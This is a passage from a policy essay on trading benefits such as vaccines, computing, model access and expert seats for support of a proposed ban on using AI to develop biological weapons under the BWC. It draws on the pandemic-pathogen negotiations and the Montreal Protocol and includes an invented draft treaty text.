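Practical help under Article XI has been real but modest. The OPCW trains chemists, helps laboratories obtain used equipment, and in 2023 opened a research and training centre near The Hague. More than 50 countries made voluntary contributions to the centre, which also served the inspectors. Donors were less ready to protect funding for the rest of the cooperation programme, and in March 2026 the Non-Aligned members and China were still complaining about money that had left it.

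### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

Indonesia obtained a more specific bargain by withholding bird flu samples that other countries needed. After complaining in 2007 that it might be unable to afford vaccines made from them, it sent very few samples to the WHO's laboratories for several years. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, suggested that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons, which American officials denied. Critics in rich countries said she was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, by hiding changes in a virus that might cause a pandemic.

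Her tactic was dangerous, but her complaint was hard to dismiss. During the 2009 flu pandemic, donors pledged about 200 million vaccine doses to poorer countries. The WHO delivered 78 million, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which puts the sharing of viruses and benefits "on an equal footing". Manufacturers that receive samples from the WHO's network sign contracts under which a vaccine maker can choose, for example, to donate at least a tenth of its production during a pandemic or to reserve a tenth at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay half its running costs, a share set at $28 million a year. The WHO spends most of this money on laboratories, surveillance and other preparations in countries that need them.

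The yearly payments have largely arrived, and more than a dozen manufacturers have signed contracts. Nobody knows whether they will deliver the vaccines on time, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. The framework covers only flu viruses with pandemic potential. Critics have also noted that a company may be able to design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample or signing a contract, a gap that matters more as biology becomes digital.

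COVID-19 gave developing states another reason to insist on contracts. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its first billion only in January 2022. Export restrictions, manufacturing problems and rich countries' early purchases contributed to the delay.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

In May 2025 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, but left the exchange of pathogens for benefits to an annex. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the annex would provide for rapid sharing of pathogens and their genetic sequences, and for "rapid and equitable access" to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed the original deadline of May 2026 and are now aiming for May 2027.

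*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, describes its main promise. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make available a target of 20% of their production of relevant products as they made it. They would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest at affordable prices. Governments celebrated the agreement in 2025, but it has not yet secured any doses because it cannot open for signature until states adopt the annex, which must also define a "participating manufacturer".

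Developing states want enforceable benefits. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost all the regional groups that spoke at the start of the September round stressed contracts with manufacturers. In November, Indonesia, speaking for the Equity Group, a coalition from several regions, told the negotiators that countries did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports an African Group proposal under which states or regions would keep control of pathogen samples and data, and a manufacturer would need an agreement with them for access and another with the WHO on benefits. Pakistan and India, each speaking for a region, supported equal treatment of access and benefits.

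In the November round, negotiators advanced their discussion of benefit-sharing under a legally binding system and of the role laboratories would play, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They will meet again in January, February and March 2027 without the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026 and is home to many of the companies whose products would be shared under the annex.

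Indonesia's example is only partly useful to states negotiating over AI. A country where a new virus appears has something that vaccine makers need at once. Most developing countries have nothing that AI companies need as urgently, apart from biological data and their consent to common rules. Their power in the BWC comes from its consensus rule, which lets them block a measure but not force a company to supply anything.

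### What each offer would cost and require

The costs in the table are rough calculations on stated assumptions, not quotations from suppliers.

| Offer | Rough cost | Likely payer | Who decides | What the provider might ask in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free DNA screening tools | No licence fee; staff time to check flagged orders | Foundations for the software, DNA suppliers for the staff | The supplier, order by order | Screening of every order |
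| AI for disease surveillance | Little for software; about $25 million a year for a continental sequencing programme | Governments, foundations, development banks | Health ministries, if donors allow it | Fast sharing of outbreak data |
| Computing and training | About $175,000 a year for eight rented chips, plus teaching | Governments or cloud companies | The donor, or a joint committee | Security rules and records of use |
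| Guaranteed model access for public laboratories | About $48,000 a year for 20 scientists | AI developers | The developer, under published criteria | Identity checks and monitoring |
| Seats on evaluation bodies | About $200,000 a year for each full-time specialist | Host governments or shared dues | The states that set up the body | Confidentiality and no conflicts of interest |
| Paid travel for delegates | About $165,000 for 33 people at one session | Donor states or shared dues | The sponsor, or the delegate's government | Attendance and sometimes a report |

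The computing figure assumes eight chips rented all year at $2.50 an hour each (8 × 8,760 × $2.50). The model figure assumes $200 a month per scientist, the price of OpenAI's and Anthropic's most expensive individual plans in 2025. The companies do not publish a price for vetted access to less restricted models. The travel figure assumes $5,000 a person. At these rates, renting chips for a dozen laboratories would cost slightly more than the BWC's yearly budget of about $2 million.

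The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation, and the SecureDNA Foundation both offer free tools that compare DNA orders with dangerous sequences. These would help a small supplier in India or South Africa meet foreign customers' requirements without buying a commercial product. But a country with no DNA suppliers would gain little directly, and the main benefit would go to everyone threatened by an attack. It is therefore hard to present the tools as a reward for supporting other restrictions.

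Disease surveillance is closer to what African governments requested. The WHO gives health authorities access to a system that searches news and other public sources for signs of outbreaks. Software can flag a suspicious cluster of illness, but people still have to collect samples, keep them cold and test them. In 2020, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention launched a $100 million genomics programme with foundations and companies. The yearly figure in the table is that sum spread over the programme's planned four years. An offer of AI alone would be much cheaper but would leave out most of what a district laboratory needs.

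Cloud computing, which Nelson would also count as assistance under Article X, would be quick to provide. But the provider would control access and could end it overnight, for commercial reasons or because its government had imposed sanctions. A useful guarantee would last several years and give users notice before any cut, with time to move their work elsewhere. Training that ends with a certificate but no access to computing would probably disappoint the scientists it was meant to help.

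Guaranteed access to models also carries a security risk. Anthropic's published misuse cases involved working scientists, so employment at a public laboratory does not prove that a request is safe. The developer could guarantee ordinary access to every qualifying laboratory and assess the most sensitive uses separately. Applicants would then need the right to written reasons for any refusal and to a review by somebody outside the company, because otherwise the developer could withdraw access whenever it chose.

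Seats on evaluation bodies would cost little and would respond most directly to Dar and Wagner. In 2024, governments with AI safety institutes set a small precedent by founding a network whose original members included Kenya and Singapore. Developers and governments would, with good reason, resist showing sensitive test results to more people. But people who write testing standards, choose acceptable levels of risk or review complaints do not need to see most of those results, so developing states could start with those roles. Seats without a vote on any of these matters would do little to change who makes the rules.

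Many BWC delegations have few staff and little money, according to NTI, and paid travel already helps some of them. Recipients would have more freedom if their governments chose the experts and shared dues covered the fares, as delegates have agreed for the science mechanism's smaller committee.

Screening software and paid travel require the least change from donor countries. Equipment, long-term access and decision-making seats would be worth more to recipients, and a donor's willingness to offer them would help show whether it is sincere.

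### Why benefits might fail

The simplest objection is that a benefit offered for a vote looks like a bribe. On this view, Niger should support a ban on AI-made weapons without payment if the ban protects it, and a few computers would not make the ban fair if it doesn't. The suspicion has some basis. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country's US aid rose by 59% on average while it held an elected seat on the Security Council. If a ban were negotiated there and new laboratories were announced the same month, people would ask whether the laboratories had been traded for votes.

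Article X offers a partial answer, because it obliges BWC members to cooperate with one another whether or not they agree on AI. Sponsors could present the help as a way to meet that existing duty, and keep providing it to states that voted against the ban. They would lose some bargaining power, since states would receive the help however they voted. But governments that have rejected help offered as charity are unlikely to be satisfied by help offered in exchange for votes.

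Voluntary funds can also lose donors when governments change or a more visible crisis appears, and the BWC trust fund would depend on voluntary contributions. The best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. Since 1991, richer countries have paid into its fund according to the UN's scale of contributions. The fund covers the agreed extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, and is run by a committee of seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. Developing countries also had extra years to comply. Every UN member has joined the protocol.

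Parties to the ozone treaty could count tonnes of chemicals, knew roughly what a new refrigerator factory would cost, and had substitutes to buy. A deal on AI and biology would lack these advantages. Nobody can measure avoided biological attacks that way, so a finance ministry would find it harder to accept fixed payments. Suggesting a share for each country to contribute, as the IAEA does, is more realistic.

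Linking benefits to safety creates a different problem, because a state can then delay a measure everyone needs until it gets something else it wants. The pandemic annex has already delayed the whole agreement by at least a year. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's head, warned negotiators in November that the real deadline was the next pandemic, "which could arrive at any time". If frontier models change as fast as Amodei expects, several generations of them could be released during a comparable delay.

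Without a link between the ban and the benefits, developing states may never receive the benefits, as the unfulfilled hopes attached to Article XI suggest. A possible compromise is to apply the link only after adoption. Every state would accept the ban immediately, but poorer countries would take on costly extra duties only once help had arrived. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators did something similar when they recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on finance and technology from others.

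Help can also provoke security accusations. In 2022 Russia alleged that public health laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States had supported, were violating the BWC. Both governments denied it and said they had publicly documented the work for years. According to Shearer and colleagues, several states at the meeting Russia requested described such projects as good examples of Article X and warned that the allegations could discourage others. Recipients can also distrust donors, as Supari's suspicion about flu samples shows. Projects run through an international body, with published budgets and recipients in charge, would be easier to defend than secretive arrangements between two governments.

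### Amodei's ban as a paired text

Amodei's proposed ban appears to have no public text, only summaries such as Xinhua's "prohibiting the use of AI to develop biological weapons". The following draft is an invented example that combines the ban with cooperation.

1. States reaffirm that the BWC forbids them to develop biological weapons by any means, including AI. Each state will prohibit and prevent such use by anyone under its jurisdiction.
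2. Each state where a company develops frontier AI models will require it to test them for this danger before release, and will send all parties a summary that contains no dangerous detail.
3. A state or company that refuses a peaceful user because of this agreement will give reasons and allow a review. It will not refuse because of nationality alone.
4. States in a position to do so will help others, on request, to detect and respond to outbreaks of any origin and to use AI in peaceful biology. A fund with agreed national shares will pay for this help.
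5. Experts from every region will help write the testing standards and review complaints. The fund will pay their costs.
6. Clauses 1 to 3 take effect at once. A developing state's duty to report on its new AI safeguards begins after it has received the help it needs to set them up.

Clause 1 is close to what Amodei requested and should face the least resistance. The word "reaffirm" matters because a new ban might imply that the BWC had not already covered AI, which could encourage someone to look for other gaps. The clause would also still allow defensive and medical research, since the BWC's restrictions depend on the purpose of the work. The Non-Aligned group could support the clause because it applies to every country, but countries that want cooperation would gain nothing from it.

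Clause 2 applies to every state, but most of the work would fall on the United States, China and the few other countries with frontier developers. That answers the complaint that powerful states write rules for others to follow. Washington would probably object that the clause creates the global regulation Kratsios rejected. A weaker version, in which governments decide their own tests and share methods voluntarily, might avoid that objection, but other states would again have to trust results they could not check.

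The third clause would be the most contested. It conflicts with American controls that treat buyers differently by country, including the rule on laboratory instruments that cites AI and possible biological weapons. It could also require AI companies to reconsider their exclusion of users in Cuba or Iran, unless they could show that sanctions law, not this agreement, was the cause. In 2025 France, Britain and the United States denied that existing treaties give states a right to particular technologies, and they would suspect that this clause would create one. Iran might call the clause too weak because it still allows refusals. Negotiators could remove the sentence on nationality and keep the duty to give reasons, though that duty would be hard to meet when the reason came from secret intelligence.

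Clause 4 is broad enough for a health minister to value even if no AI-assisted attack ever happens. It uses the phrase "in a position to do so" from Article X, which donors have already accepted, and "on request", which prevents donors from choosing the projects alone. Governments that prefer purely voluntary giving would oppose the agreed shares. If they got the shares removed, the clause would repeat a promise developing states have had since 1975, with a new reason to ask for it.

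Under clause 5, Uganda or Panama could insist on a real part in decisions without asking to see the most dangerous test results. The United States has resisted similar language on geographical representation in Geneva, though it might accept "experts from every region" more easily than a formula for dividing seats. Small countries would need time to train their own experts. Otherwise the same few specialists from India, Brazil and South Africa would fill most of the places.

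Clause 6 keeps a state from blocking the ban after adoption by arguing over the fund, but it cannot stop a state from blocking the text beforehand in a forum that works by consensus. Some Non-Aligned delegations would dislike clauses 1 to 3 starting immediately, because they regard the treaty as a whole and would remember other benefits that were supposed to come later. Security-minded governments would worry instead that a country could claim for years that it had not received enough help. Clause 6 therefore postpones only the new reporting duty. Article IV of the BWC already obliges every party to prevent private people from making biological weapons, and delaying that duty would make the paired text worse than no text.

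A sponsor could take the draft to the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it over American or Iranian objections, but only as a recommendation that could not oblige anyone to pay. In the BWC it would carry more weight, but any of the 189 members could block it. Washington would object mainly to clauses 2 and 3, and donors to clause 4. If negotiators removed all three to reach consensus, the draft would keep only Amodei's ban and some seats for experts, with no fund for their travel.
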